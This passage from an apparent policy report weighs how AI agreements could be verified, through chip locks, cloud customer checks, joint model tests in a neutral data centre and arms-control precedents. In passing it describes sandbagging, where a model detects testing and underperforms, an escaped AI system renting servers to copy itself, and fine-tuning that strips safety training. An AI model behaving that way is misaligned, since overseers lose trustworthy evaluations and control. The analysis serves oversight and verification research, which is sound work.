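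DVDs succeeded commercially even though their copy protection failed, because most customers kept buying films. Nvidia could likewise accept some mining as long as more cards reached gamers. An agreement that limits frontier training could still work if a few hundred chips were unlocked, but a ban on running a particular dangerous model could not.

### A lock on copies that are already public

The biggest difference is that copy protection tries to keep unprotected copies of a film or game from getting out. Biddle and colleagues assume that some users will always manage to copy any widely distributed work, after which the copies spread and protecting the original achieves little. Developers of open models publish the weights themselves, so users don't have to break any protection to copy them.

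Restricting the use of such a model is therefore closer to another idea that Biddle and colleagues examined, making every player refuse unlicensed copies. Studios would put an invisible mark in each film or song, and a detector in the customer's device would look for it. Biddle and colleagues expected this to fail because a device with a detector is less useful than the same device without one, so people would buy it only if the law left them no choice. They also predicted that pirates would defeat hardware detectors within days, while customers expected to keep the hardware for years.

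Part of this prediction would not apply to an allowlist. The detectors would have shared a secret key, which somebody was bound to extract, but a chip can check an allowlist's signature with only a public key. Removing an invisible mark is also easier than finding a forbidden model with the same hash as an approved one. The commercial objection still applies. Xbox One owners got new games for accepting Microsoft's updates, but gaming-card owners who accepted an allowlist would mainly lose the ability to run certain models.

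One unlocked machine can also serve many people. People who want to play pirated games generally have to modify their own consoles, so the difficulty of attacking each console limited the damage to Microsoft. A language model produces text, which can be sent anywhere, so a person with one unlocked eight-chip server could answer requests from dozens of customers whose own chips all enforced the list. Such hidden services would be small, and customers would have to find them, which would give investigators a chance to find them too.

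### Gaming cards and inspected data centres

These precedents suggest that restrictions on gaming cards and personal computers would bring a delay of months or perhaps a few years, but they give little reason to expect lasting control. Cards already in people's homes would remain unrestricted, as they did in 2021, because their owners could keep the old drivers. New cards could be built not to work with old drivers, but one software bypass or manufacturer mistake would probably unlock most cards of the same generation.

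A manufacturer might get closer to the Xbox One's security record by letting gaming cards run only programs it had signed. The cards would then be about as restricted as a console, and people who use them for research, engineering or their own software would have to buy different hardware.

Still, a delay can be useful. If a newly published model turned out to be dangerous, preventing most people from running it on new cards for a year would give others time to fix the security flaws it could exploit. But anyone with an older card could run the model immediately, so the restriction would delay casual users much more than determined attackers.

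The case for inspected data centres is stronger. The Xbox One shows that engineers can build a mass-produced device that resists tampering by its owner for years, and a protection in a data centre only has to last until the next update or inspection. If inspectors came every three months and could recognise an altered chip, even a protection that took six months to break would be useful.

Mistakes like Nvidia's faulty driver could also happen in a data centre, since its chips would accept any software the manufacturer had signed. But they would be easier to correct. Each signature could have an expiry date, unlike the one on Nvidia's driver, and the verifier could require the operator to install a corrected version on every chip within days. Requiring a second organisation to test and sign each release would make such mistakes less likely.

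None of these precedents involved inspectors, so they cannot show how well locks and inspections would work together. Visual checks would catch only some attacks. For example, the bypass NiceHash released was software and left no mark on the card, so inspectors would also have to check what the chips were running to detect something similar.

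## Customer checks by cloud providers

People who rent a chip have no physical access to it, so they have no lock to break. The company that owns the chip can ask who they are, keep a record and cut them off. A know-your-customer duty would legally require providers to establish who their customers are and, in some versions, what they intend to do.

### What a provider would have to do

The idea comes from banking. American banks must identify their customers, find out who really owns the companies they deal with, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapted these duties for companies that rent out computing. Under their scheme a provider would:

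- collect a company's name, proof of incorporation and list of directors, along with the birth date, nationality, home address and identity number of its key people and owners;
- check these details against government registries;
- ask in general terms what the computing is for, and whether the customer will rent it on to someone else;
- watch for changes in use that don't fit the stated purpose;
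- report customers who match a high-risk profile to the government;
- refuse service where the rules require it, and keep records of what it provided or refused.

"Owners" here includes anyone who controls the company or holds at least 25% of it, which makes it harder to hide behind a shell company. The high-risk profile might include being on a sanctions list, strong links to a country of concern, money of unclear origin, or a request for far more computing than today's leading models need. Someone with a clean record who rents one chip to fine-tune a model for fraud would match none of these.

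### Renting chips and using a hosted model

A company that rents out chips knows how many each customer has and for how long, because it bills for them. Confidentiality terms normally stop it from looking at what the chips are doing, and the Confidential Computing described earlier can make this technically impossible. A company that runs a model for its customers also handles every prompt and answer.

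| How someone gets the model | What a provider can see | What a provider can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Rents chips and loads any model | Identity, payment, type of chip, hours | The whole account |
| Uses an open model on a company's servers | Also prompts and answers | Single requests or the account, but other companies offer the same model |
| Uses a closed model from its developer | Also prompts and answers | Single requests or the account, with few other places to go |
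| Runs downloaded weights on their own machine | No provider is involved | Nothing |

Customers who rent chips can claim any purpose for them. Egan and Heim concede that such claims are hard to verify, and suggest looking at chip-hours, the type of cluster and how its chips are connected. These are reasonable clues to a large training run, but they provide very little information about a job on one chip.

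### A trigger based on chip-hours

Egan and Heim proposed applying the full checks only above a compute threshold. They suggested initially setting it at roughly the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models in 2023. Only a handful of models would have reached it, and their developers could easily afford the paperwork, since GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train.

The provider can work out a customer's total from its own bills. At the rate assumed earlier, an H100 performs

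4 × 10^14 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per hour

The provider multiplies this by the chip-hours the customer has used and keeps a running total. Warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold give the provider time to do the checks. If the customer reaches the threshold without passing them, the provider ends access. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either very little computing or an enormous amount. Also, an order worth tens of millions of dollars usually goes through a sales team, so the provider already knows about it.

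Even for large customers, a running total of compute is only a rough guide to the size of a training run. Developers run experiments before the final training run, and their total may be two to four times what that run takes. Inference also adds to the total, so a company running a chatbot on 10,000 H100s would pass 10^26 FLOP in about 289 days without training anything. Egan and Heim left inference for later work.

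They also deliberately left out small models, although they knew that some already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons. They thought a threshold low enough to cover every model would burden the industry and "capture too much information to be useful". They would leave the risks from small models to other safeguards, such as intelligence work on dangerous groups.

### The law in the United States, the EU and China

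American policy on customer checks began as a response to hackers, who were renting servers from American companies, attacking from them, and moving to new ones before investigators could catch up. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for hacking. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the reporting threshold was 10^26 operations on a very large cluster.

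The department combined both orders in a proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule covers rented computing on which customers can run software of their choice, from a share of one machine to a whole server, including free trials. It would apply to rented AI chips, but probably not to a chatbot or a hosted model, where the provider chooses the software.

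Providers would collect every customer's name, address, payment details, e-mail address, telephone number and internet address. They would have to verify the identities only of foreign customers and foreign owners, using documents or other methods of their choice. They would need a procedure for refusing or closing an account when they could not verify someone, and would keep records for two years after an account was closed or last used. Foreign resellers would have to run similar checks. If one did not, the American provider would have to stop doing business with it within 30 days.

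The identity checks in this rule have no compute threshold, so a foreign customer who rented one H100 for an afternoon would have to pass them. The duty to report training would apply only to the largest runs. The rule covers a broader set of customers than Egan and Heim's scheme, but it does not require providers to ask those customers what they are doing.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports and for the new duties on foreign resellers. The 2021 order stayed in force, so the department could still require identity checks, but it does not seem to have done so. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed, based on a copy from March 2025.

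Congress has since concentrated on China's access to rented chips. American export controls cover shipping a chip but generally not renting it out, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). Data centres in South-East Asia and the Middle East have therefore been able to rent chips to Chinese companies that could not import the same chips without a licence. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). At the end of July the Senate had not yet voted on the bill, and an earlier version had stalled there.

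According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, the bill would let the government extend export controls to remote access if it found a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The Commerce Department would choose which chips, countries and uses to cover. The bill would not itself create a know-your-customer duty, but cloud companies could hardly comply with the resulting controls without identifying their customers. That would be a big change. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) says that for nearly twenty years these companies have built their compliance systems on the understanding that renting out computing power is not an export. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, supports the bill, but its *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

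The EU's AI Act has no equivalent. It puts duties on companies that develop, supply or use AI, but does not require cloud companies to identify the people who rent their chips. China comes closer, though for different reasons. Its Cybersecurity Law requires users of basic internet services to give their real identities, and its 2023 rules on synthetic media require companies that offer such tools to verify users, for example through a telephone or identity number. These rules apply regardless of how much computing someone uses, and they also help the state control what people publish.

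### One day on one H100

A provider cannot detect a small fine-tuning job using a threshold set for frontier training. An H100 performs about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP in one day. At that rate, a customer with one chip would take about 7,900 years to reach a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and the provider would see the first warning, at 50% of the threshold, after nearly 4,000 years.

The 29-hour fine-tuning job described earlier is 2.4 million times too small for that threshold. Even the small reinforcement-learning run, at 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, is more than 50,000 times too small. To cover such jobs, a regulator would have to lower the trigger a very long way:

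| Trigger in FLOP | H100-hours | Cost at the median H200 rental price | What reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 69 million | $300 million | 10,000 chips for 289 days |
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | $30 million | 10,000 chips for 29 days |
| 10^23 | 69,000 | $300,000 | Eight chips for a year |
| 10^21 | 690 | $3,000 | One chip for 29 days |
| 4.2 × 10^19 | 29 | $125 | One chip for 29 hours |

Even a trigger set at the last row's level would miss the ten-example jobs that can undo a model's safety training. If each example were 1,000 tokens long, one pass through them with a 70-billion-parameter model would take about ten seconds of computation on one H100, less time than loading the model. A trigger based on chip-hours is useless at this scale, and the only remaining option is to check everyone who rents a suitable chip.

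### What checking everyone would cost

The financial cost of these checks is probably the smaller problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that identifying a customer and recording the result would take an employee 20 minutes and cost $39. It put the total cost of its rule at $270,672 to $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because the bureau did not know how many resellers the rule would affect, so it used anywhere from 25 to 1,837 firms. The upper figure assumes 1,000 new foreign accounts per firm each year, which looks high for a small reseller and low for one of the four companies that dominate the market.

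If a million people a year opened accounts to rent AI chips, checking them at $39 each would cost $39 million. That is little compared with what cloud companies earn from AI, but each check would add almost a third to the price of a single $125 job. Costs can also grow well beyond the first estimate, as American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, according to Egan and Heim.

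False alarms would be a bigger problem. Suppose 100 of those million customers planned something forbidden, and the provider's checks flagged half of them along with 1% of everyone else. The provider would flag about 10,000 innocent customers and 50 guilty ones, so only about one in 200 flagged customers would be guilty. Assuming the checks catch half is generous, because a person fine-tuning a model for fraud and a person fine-tuning one for customer service may rent the same chip for the same number of hours.

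To do better, the provider would have to read customers' training data or prompts to find out what they were doing. Egan and Heim designed their scheme to avoid this, partly because companies would object to exposing trade secrets and customers would leave American providers. Even if providers read no data, a scheme that covered everyone would harm privacy, because it would collect passports and home addresses from students and hobbyists, and thieves or governments might get hold of the records.

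A tiered system would reduce these costs. Egan and Heim suggest light identity checks for all customers, under the 2021 order, and full investigation only above the frontier threshold. The provider would then know who had rented the single H100 but would not try to determine why.

### The June 2026 directive

Hosted models should be the easiest case for customer checks, since the provider controls every request. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export-control directive covering Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most advanced models at the time. The directive required it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all customers (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

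The directive did not demand a general shutdown, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. But ICT Business' *US Government Orders Suspension of Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Models* reports that separating permitted users from forbidden ones would have required verifying every user's nationality. Anthropic could not do this in real time for the models' users, who it said numbered in the hundreds of millions.

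Ordinary account data would not have established a customer's nationality. An internet address can suggest which country someone is in, but millions of foreign nationals live in the United States and many Americans live abroad. A payment card adds little. Nationality is even harder to establish for business accounts, because one account may serve thousands of employees and the company that opened it has no single nationality. The minimum data in the January 2024 proposal did not include nationality. Egan and Heim's list did, but only for a company's owners and key people, who seldom write the prompts.

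Anthropic also disputed the reason for the directive. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department later lifted the controls without explaining them, and that access was back by 1 July. The episode gave providers a reason to prepare for similar orders. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider internal controls on users' nationality.

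The episode is good evidence that a government can cut off all outside access to a hosted model, but poor evidence that it can restrict access selectively. The government sent one letter to one company, and within hours nobody outside the company could use either model. A foreign inspector could have confirmed much of this by trying to log in. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get around the safeguards.

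None of this would work with downloaded weights. If a government gave Moonshot the same order about Kimi K3, Moonshot could close its own service, but Featherless and other companies would still have the model on their servers. Separate orders might close those services too, at least in countries that cooperated. Neither the orders nor nationality checks would affect people who had already copied the weights to their own machines, because they do not have to ask anyone for access.

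### Ways round the checks

Egan and Heim expect AI developers to try to avoid being reported by dividing a big project among several accounts or providers. People do the same with cash when they split up transactions to stay under the $10,000 a day above which US banks must file a report, which is a crime. Egan and Heim propose that providers share information, perhaps with a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. Competition law may restrict such sharing, so they ask the government for guidance on what the law allows.

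A frontier training run is hard to split across providers because its chips need fast connections. A LoRA job is much easier to split because the customer can save a few gigabytes of progress and resume at another provider. A customer could avoid a check triggered at 29 hours by renting a chip from each of five companies for six hours. The companies would catch this only if they shared records on very small customers.

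Small resellers are another weak point. The Bureau of Industry and Security counted roughly 1,800 American telecommunications resellers, about 99% of them with fewer than 500 employees, but it did not know how many resell cloud computing. It refused to exempt small firms because hackers would then use them. Yet a firm with a few staff is likely to do the checks less well than Amazon or Microsoft, and has more to lose by turning customers away. Some respondents to an earlier consultation doubted that the checks would work, since skilled hackers know how to get past identity verification.

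Customers can also rent from providers abroad. The 2024 proposal did not treat foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies as American providers, and it reached independent foreign companies only if they resold American services. Egan and Heim propose common standards among countries, modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering and publishes a list of countries that fail to follow them. The United States could also threaten to withhold chips, though this threat is stronger against a company planning to buy thousands of new chips than against one that already has a few hundred and is content to rent them out.

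Finally, people can avoid these checks by using their own hardware. Egan and Heim raise the possibility of requiring large companies to monitor their in-house computing in the same way, but only above the frontier threshold. Customer checks therefore cover only the first of the three test cases, where the person rents chips in a declared data centre. The owners of the office server and the personal computer have no provider to check them once they have bought the machine.

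### What the checks would still achieve

Supporters of customer checks may reply that checks can be useful without stopping everyone. A person planning a crime would have to give a real name, steal someone else's or find a careless provider, all of which take effort or add risk. If police later traced a fraud campaign to a rented server, they could get a payment source and a list of internet addresses from the provider's records. Investigators often start with less than that, although the records would not show which model had run on the server.

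Evidence from banking gives this reply some support. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, when regulators did not enforce them. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Customers also became more evasive, as Egan and Heim acknowledge, so the extra reports do not prove that crime fell.

Egan and Heim mention that customer checks could also hinder an AI system that had escaped its operators' control. Such a system might try to rent computers and run copies of itself. It would have more trouble deceiving a provider that accepted only verified people and companies than one that asked for an e-mail address and a card number. For this purpose the checks would have to cover small accounts too, because a system could start with a single server.

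How much the checks would hinder a human depends on the model they want to run. Someone turned away by cloud providers would have to buy an expensive server to run Kimi K3, or put up with much slower machines. But if a model that fits on a gaming graphics card were enough, they could buy the card and wouldn't need a provider.

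## Verifying what AI is used for or able to do

A cloud provider that has checked a customer's identity still doesn't know what the customer's model can do or what the customer uses it for. Governments care more about those two things than about chips, so an agreement could set rules on abilities or uses directly, instead of limiting computing power as a stand-in for them.

### Three kinds of rule

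A compute rule limits how much hardware someone may own or how much computation may go into a model. A capability rule bans any model that can do a particular thing, such as pass an agreed test of hacking skill. A use rule bans the use of AI for a particular task, even if the same model is allowed for other tasks.

| Kind of rule | Example | Evidence of compliance | What the evidence leaves open |
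|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | No training run above 10^25 FLOP | Chip counts, and records that account for the chips' time | What a model below the limit can do |
| Capability | No model that can break into a simulated company network | Test results, and proof that the tested model is the one in use | Models that nobody has declared |
| Use | No AI may order a nuclear launch | Records or observation of how the organisation does the task | Anything the organisation does out of inspectors' sight |

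Baker and colleagues restate many rules on AI capabilities and uses as checks on models, data and code. For example, a ban on deploying a dangerous model becomes a check that large data centres produce no new outputs from it. A limit on military AI becomes a check that developers did not train their largest models on weapons data.

These checks are coarse. A verifier might be able to confirm that 90% of a frontier model's training data follows a rule, but not necessarily that all of it does, because breaking the rule in the rest may take little compute. Baker and colleagues also note that a small model is often enough for a narrow military task. Even full compliance may not achieve a rule's purpose, because a model that scores below the limit on the agreed test can still be dangerous.

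### How rivals could test a declared model

A state has little reason to accept a rival developer's own test results. Scher and Thiergart name three difficulties in testing another country's model: making sure it is the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and having tests that work. Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a neutral data centre to address the first two in *Verification for International AI Governance*. The parties would build and guard it together, and it would run computations on data that neither side could read.

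With the methods described in earlier sections, a joint test could work as follows:

1. The parties agree on the subject of the test, the score that counts as a violation, and the conditions, such as which tools the model may use and how many attempts it gets.
2. The developer gives the verifier a hash of the weights and of the software around them. This commits the developer to one version without revealing it.
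3. The verifier commits to its test questions in the same way. It keeps them secret so that the developer cannot prepare the model for them, and the hash stops it from changing them later.
4. Both sides load their encrypted files into the neutral data centre, which checks them against the hashes and runs the test using code that both have approved.
5. The data centre releases only the result.
6. Once the model is in use, the verifier confirms that it is the tested one, through attestation or by recomputing a sample of its outputs.

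A yes-or-no result reveals one bit. A thousand such results would fill 125 bytes, while Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 TB, so nobody could steal a model this way. A longer report would help explain why a model failed, but Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes could contain an algorithm or some of the training data.

If a test is secret, the developer cannot see whether the test program is also searching for trade secrets. Harack and colleagues suggest "meta-evaluations", ways to show that a private test does what its owner claims. They expect these to make fake tests much harder to pass off as real, but never to be perfect.

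Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will learn to spread training over many small sites with little loss. Still, they say the neutral data centre needs more research, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.

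### What the tests miss

A test can miss an ability that a model shows only occasionally. Suppose a model succeeds at a forbidden task once in 1,000 attempts. Testers who make 100 attempts have a 90% chance of seeing no success, while a criminal who makes 3,000 has a 95% chance of at least one. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated network attack with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19. At that price, 3,000 attempts would cost about $3,600.

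A model may also do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. This may happen because the developer trained it to fail or because the model detects that it is being tested. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging among the open problems of evaluation, and Scher and Thiergart say the science of evaluation is at an early stage.

Baker and colleagues give several reasons why testing only the public version of a model isn't enough, even though it avoids the need for a neutral data centre. A dishonest company could recognise the testers from their prompts or internet addresses and give them different answers. Public tests also don't cover models that a state or company uses only internally, for example to run cyberattacks.

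A model's abilities can change after it is tested. New software tools can let an old model do things it couldn't do before, and two models that each fail a test might pass it together. Fine-tuning is a bigger problem for open-weight models, because anyone can fine-tune them. Testers can account for some of these changes by fine-tuning the model before they test it, but they can't anticipate every later method.

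Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's permission, so there are no secrets to protect and no doubt about which model is being tested. A rule against publishing models with a certain ability would therefore be fairly easy to check, but a test after publication comes too late to stop people from copying the weights.

Privately modified models are much harder to check, because a verifier can test only models it knows about. Baker and colleagues point out that even a perfect set of tests would be useless against a hidden model. In all three test cases, the person has no reason to declare the modified model, and if it runs on an office server or a personal computer, no verifier would ever test it.

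Public information could help to find some undeclared models. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews 24 tools that nuclear inspectors use and considers which would suit AI. One of the most practical is a database that automatically gathers news reports, company announcements and scientific papers twice a day, which analysts then check by hand. Researchers could build a version for AI without any government's consent. It might pick up a model that someone had leaked or mentioned in a paper, but it would be unlikely to find one that a single person had fine-tuned at home.

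### Why use rules are hard to verify

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) examined 24 weapons technologies to learn why states have managed to limit some and not others. They focused on two properties. A technology is *distinguishable* if outsiders can tell military from civilian activity by how the equipment looks, how people make it, where they deploy it, or how long it takes to convert. It is *integrated* if armed forces and the wider economy use it for many purposes.

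When military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely to detect cheating. When a technology has many uses, a close look reveals more secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. States can usually cope with one of these problems, but not with both:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: limits with few obstacles to verification | Warships and combat aircraft: limits that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
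| **Hard to distinguish** | Production of nuclear material: states accept intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

Military and civilian rockets became easier to tell apart between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flight. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and took off from well-known sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed to limits on missiles.

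A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite can repair it or wreck it. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviets wanted it to cover the Space Shuttle, which the Americans regarded as civilian. Inspections might have settled the dispute, but a 1984 report by the Reagan administration said they could reveal too much about American military and civilian activities in space.

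Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to have both problems. A military system may look just like a civilian one from outside because its purpose is hidden in the software, and an inspector who could read that software might learn about many other weapons and products. Their evidence on technologies with both problems is limited, because the group contains only five and they sorted the cases themselves. They also say that other factors, such as the balance of power, affect whether states agree. But the pattern is consistent, since the only agreement in that group is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

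Joint tests in a neutral data centre would reduce the second problem by keeping most secrets hidden. They would help less with the first, because testing what a model can do does not show what its owner uses it for.

### AI in nuclear command

A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons rates poorly on both properties. The software could run on one ordinary server that inspectors could not distinguish from others on the same base. If the software around it were changed, a model that summarises radar data for an officer could send an order straight to a missile crew. An inspector who examined the system closely enough to rule this out would also learn how to disrupt it, so no nuclear power is likely to allow such an inspection.

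China and the United States have nevertheless made commitments of this kind. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two years later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to involve humans in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".

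Trump and Xi's agreement on military AI restricts how AI is used, but neither side has announced a way to check compliance. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Bessent did not say which actions are major, or how much a human has to do to count as involved. An officer who approved 100 targets an hour from an AI-generated list would spend an average of 36 seconds on each, and a government could still say that a human had made every decision.

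A state could show that written procedures exist, or let foreign observers watch an exercise. Neither would prove much, because the state could change the software the next day. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of work.

The commitment may still have some value, because governments have their own reasons for not letting software start a nuclear war. If both sides intend to comply, they mainly need a way to clear up misunderstandings. In September 2026, China and the US agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Either side could use such a channel to ask what had happened, but not to confirm that the answer was true.

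### AI that does AI research

Some people fear that AI systems will improve their successors faster than anyone can control, so an agreement might ban AI from doing AI research (some proposed treaties on training would restrict the research itself). This use is again hard to distinguish from others, because an agent that repairs a training program does much the same work as one that repairs a web shop, and the same agent can switch between the two in seconds. The drafters would also have to decide whether the ban covers an engineer who accepts a few lines of code from an AI assistant. Checking compliance would expose a company's algorithms, which are among its most valuable secrets.

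This rule is easier to verify than the one on nuclear command because of the scale involved. By the earlier estimate, 10,000 agents need about 800 chips, which would probably be in a data centre that the verifier can monitor. The operator could commit to a record of everything the agents read and wrote. A program in the neutral data centre could then classify a random sample of the record and release only the percentage that looked like AI research.

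A limit on restricted research would be easier to verify than a ban, because the classifier would make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged about 2% of ordinary programming, and the exact error rate varied between companies, the verifier could hardly tell a company that did no restricted research from one that devoted 1% of its agents to it, but could easily spot one that devoted 40%. A few agents on an office server would escape the check, though they would contribute little to a large research programme.

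### Biological and chemical weapons

Two treaties ban the harmful uses of widely used technologies. The Biological Weapons Convention bans microbes and toxins in types and amounts that have no peaceful justification, but it has no verification system. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar ban for chemicals and an organisation of inspectors to check it.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
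|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
| Declarations | Annual reports, which many states do not send and nobody checks | Mandatory for weapons, and for factories that handle listed chemicals above set amounts |
| Limits on quantity | No fixed figures | At most one tonne per state of the most dangerous listed chemicals, for permitted purposes only |
| Inspections | None | Routine visits to declared sites, and "challenge inspections" anywhere at 12 hours' notice |
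| Main achievement | Nearly every state has renounced these weapons | Members destroyed all declared stocks, about 72,000 tonnes |
| Main failure | A huge secret Soviet programme | Undeclared weapons that attackers later used |

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its bioweapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions, but learned the extent of the programme only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989.

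Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for the convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would put defence and business secrets at risk. These are the two problems Vaynman and Volpe describe.

The chemical convention achieved more, partly because armed forces use poisons for little besides weapons, so inspections reveal few other military secrets. Chemical companies worried about their trade secrets and won limits on what inspectors could see. But the system worked best on what states had declared. After Syria joined in 2013, inspectors found gaps in its declaration but could not establish what it had kept. International investigators later concluded that its forces had continued to use sarin and chlorine. Russia reported in 2017 that it had destroyed its entire stock. The following year, attackers in the English city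 of Salisbury used Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, and Britain held Russia responsible.

Challenge inspections were meant for such suspicions, but no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. A request is a public accusation, and the accused state has time to move a small amount of material before inspectors arrive.

Chemical weapons verification relies on quantities. Inspectors can find a military stockpile because it takes tonnes of material and large factories, but an assassin needs less than a gram, which they could easily miss. Rules based on compute can likewise catch large projects but miss small ones. Published models are more like microbes, because someone who keeps one copy of a model's weights can make any number of others, just as someone who keeps one vial can grow as much as they want. In both cases, inspectors learn little by counting what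 a state has declared.

### Closer checks and secrets

Governments have to decide how much doubt about compliance they will accept in return for keeping their secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) illustrates this with the negotiations on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so a full ban needed inspections. The United States asked for seven a year and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive checks.

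Daley argues that in AI, each attempt to solve this problem makes another part of it worse. More access gives a rival more valuable information. Less access leaves more doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access. Better analysis does not solve this, because an AI program that finds more violations in a data centre's records can also work out more about everything else in them.

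Daley's example is a duty to declare large training runs in advance, which is one of the easier AI rules to check. Checking rules on how AI is used requires closer inspection, so this effect should be stronger for them. Harack and colleagues' neutral data centre is the best available answer, because it could examine records in detail and release almost nothing. But it could not examine a system that a state refuses to connect, and armed forces are the most likely to refuse.

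The problem would also return whenever a result was unclear. Baker and colleagues write that a verifier could then ask for an explanation, concentrate its checks on the suspicious site, let the tests release more detail, and, as a last resort, have people read the code. In an emergency, it could demand that the chips be switched off during the investigation. Most of these steps reveal more than the one before, so a state would have to give up the most secrecy when relations were worst.

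### Narrower rules

Some rules need much less evidence than a general ban. Baker and colleagues describe several:

- If an agreement only caps how many chips each party may own, the verifier just has to look for undeclared chips. It doesn't need to know what any of them are doing.
- If an agreement requires a party to do something, such as give other countries access to a particular model, the verifier only has to confirm that it happened. It can ignore everything else the party does.
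- If an agreement covers development but not deployment, or the reverse, the verifier can sort the computing into those two groups and inspect only one of them.

Harack and colleagues compare broader types of agreement. They think states could already verify a joint project that each supplies with chips or money, because they would run it together. Agreements to share chips or research are partly verifiable, but the giver has to accept that the receiver may misuse them later. A shared system for detecting AI emergencies is not verifiable today, but they think it might be in five years.

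None of these rules directly addresses small-scale use. Harack and colleagues expect that exempting less powerful hardware, such as gaming cards, would make an agreement much easier to carry out but leave a significant share of AI work outside it.

A duty to act could still help indirectly. For example, an agreement might require every large model to pass through a joint test before its developer publishes the weights. A verifier could confirm that the test took place much more easily than it could confirm that nobody has misused the model. The duty would affect which models people can later download and run at home, but not the ones they already have.

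### Checking the product instead of the AI

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that where states cannot verify limits on a technology, they may do better to watch for harmful behaviour. But they can then respond only after the damage is done. For some harms, states could respond earlier, when the person responsible has finished using the AI but still needs something from a supplier.

Biological weapons are the clearest example. Someone who wanted to build a virus from its genetic sequence would normally order pieces of DNA from a company that makes them. The company can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and ask the customer for proof of a legitimate purpose. This screening works equally well whether the customer got advice from a model in a data centre, a model on a gaming card or a textbook. An inspector could easily test this screening by placing trial orders for disguised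 dangerous sequences and counting how many the company refused.

DNA checks have weaknesses similar to those of cloud providers' customer checks. A buyer can split an order among several companies or find one that doesn't check, and some laboratories have machines to make short pieces of DNA themselves. AI design tools may also produce a protein that works like a known toxin but has an unfamiliar sequence. These gaps are smaller than the gap in AI monitoring, because making a working virus still takes equipment, materials and skill, which people can't download.

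There are fewer places to check for other harms. A fraudster needs a bank account to receive the money, so banks can catch some fraud no matter how the messages were written. A hacker needs nothing from a supplier except an internet connection, and the main defence is to repair software flaws before hackers exploit them. One person can make synthetic abuse images and keep them on a single computer without involving anyone else.

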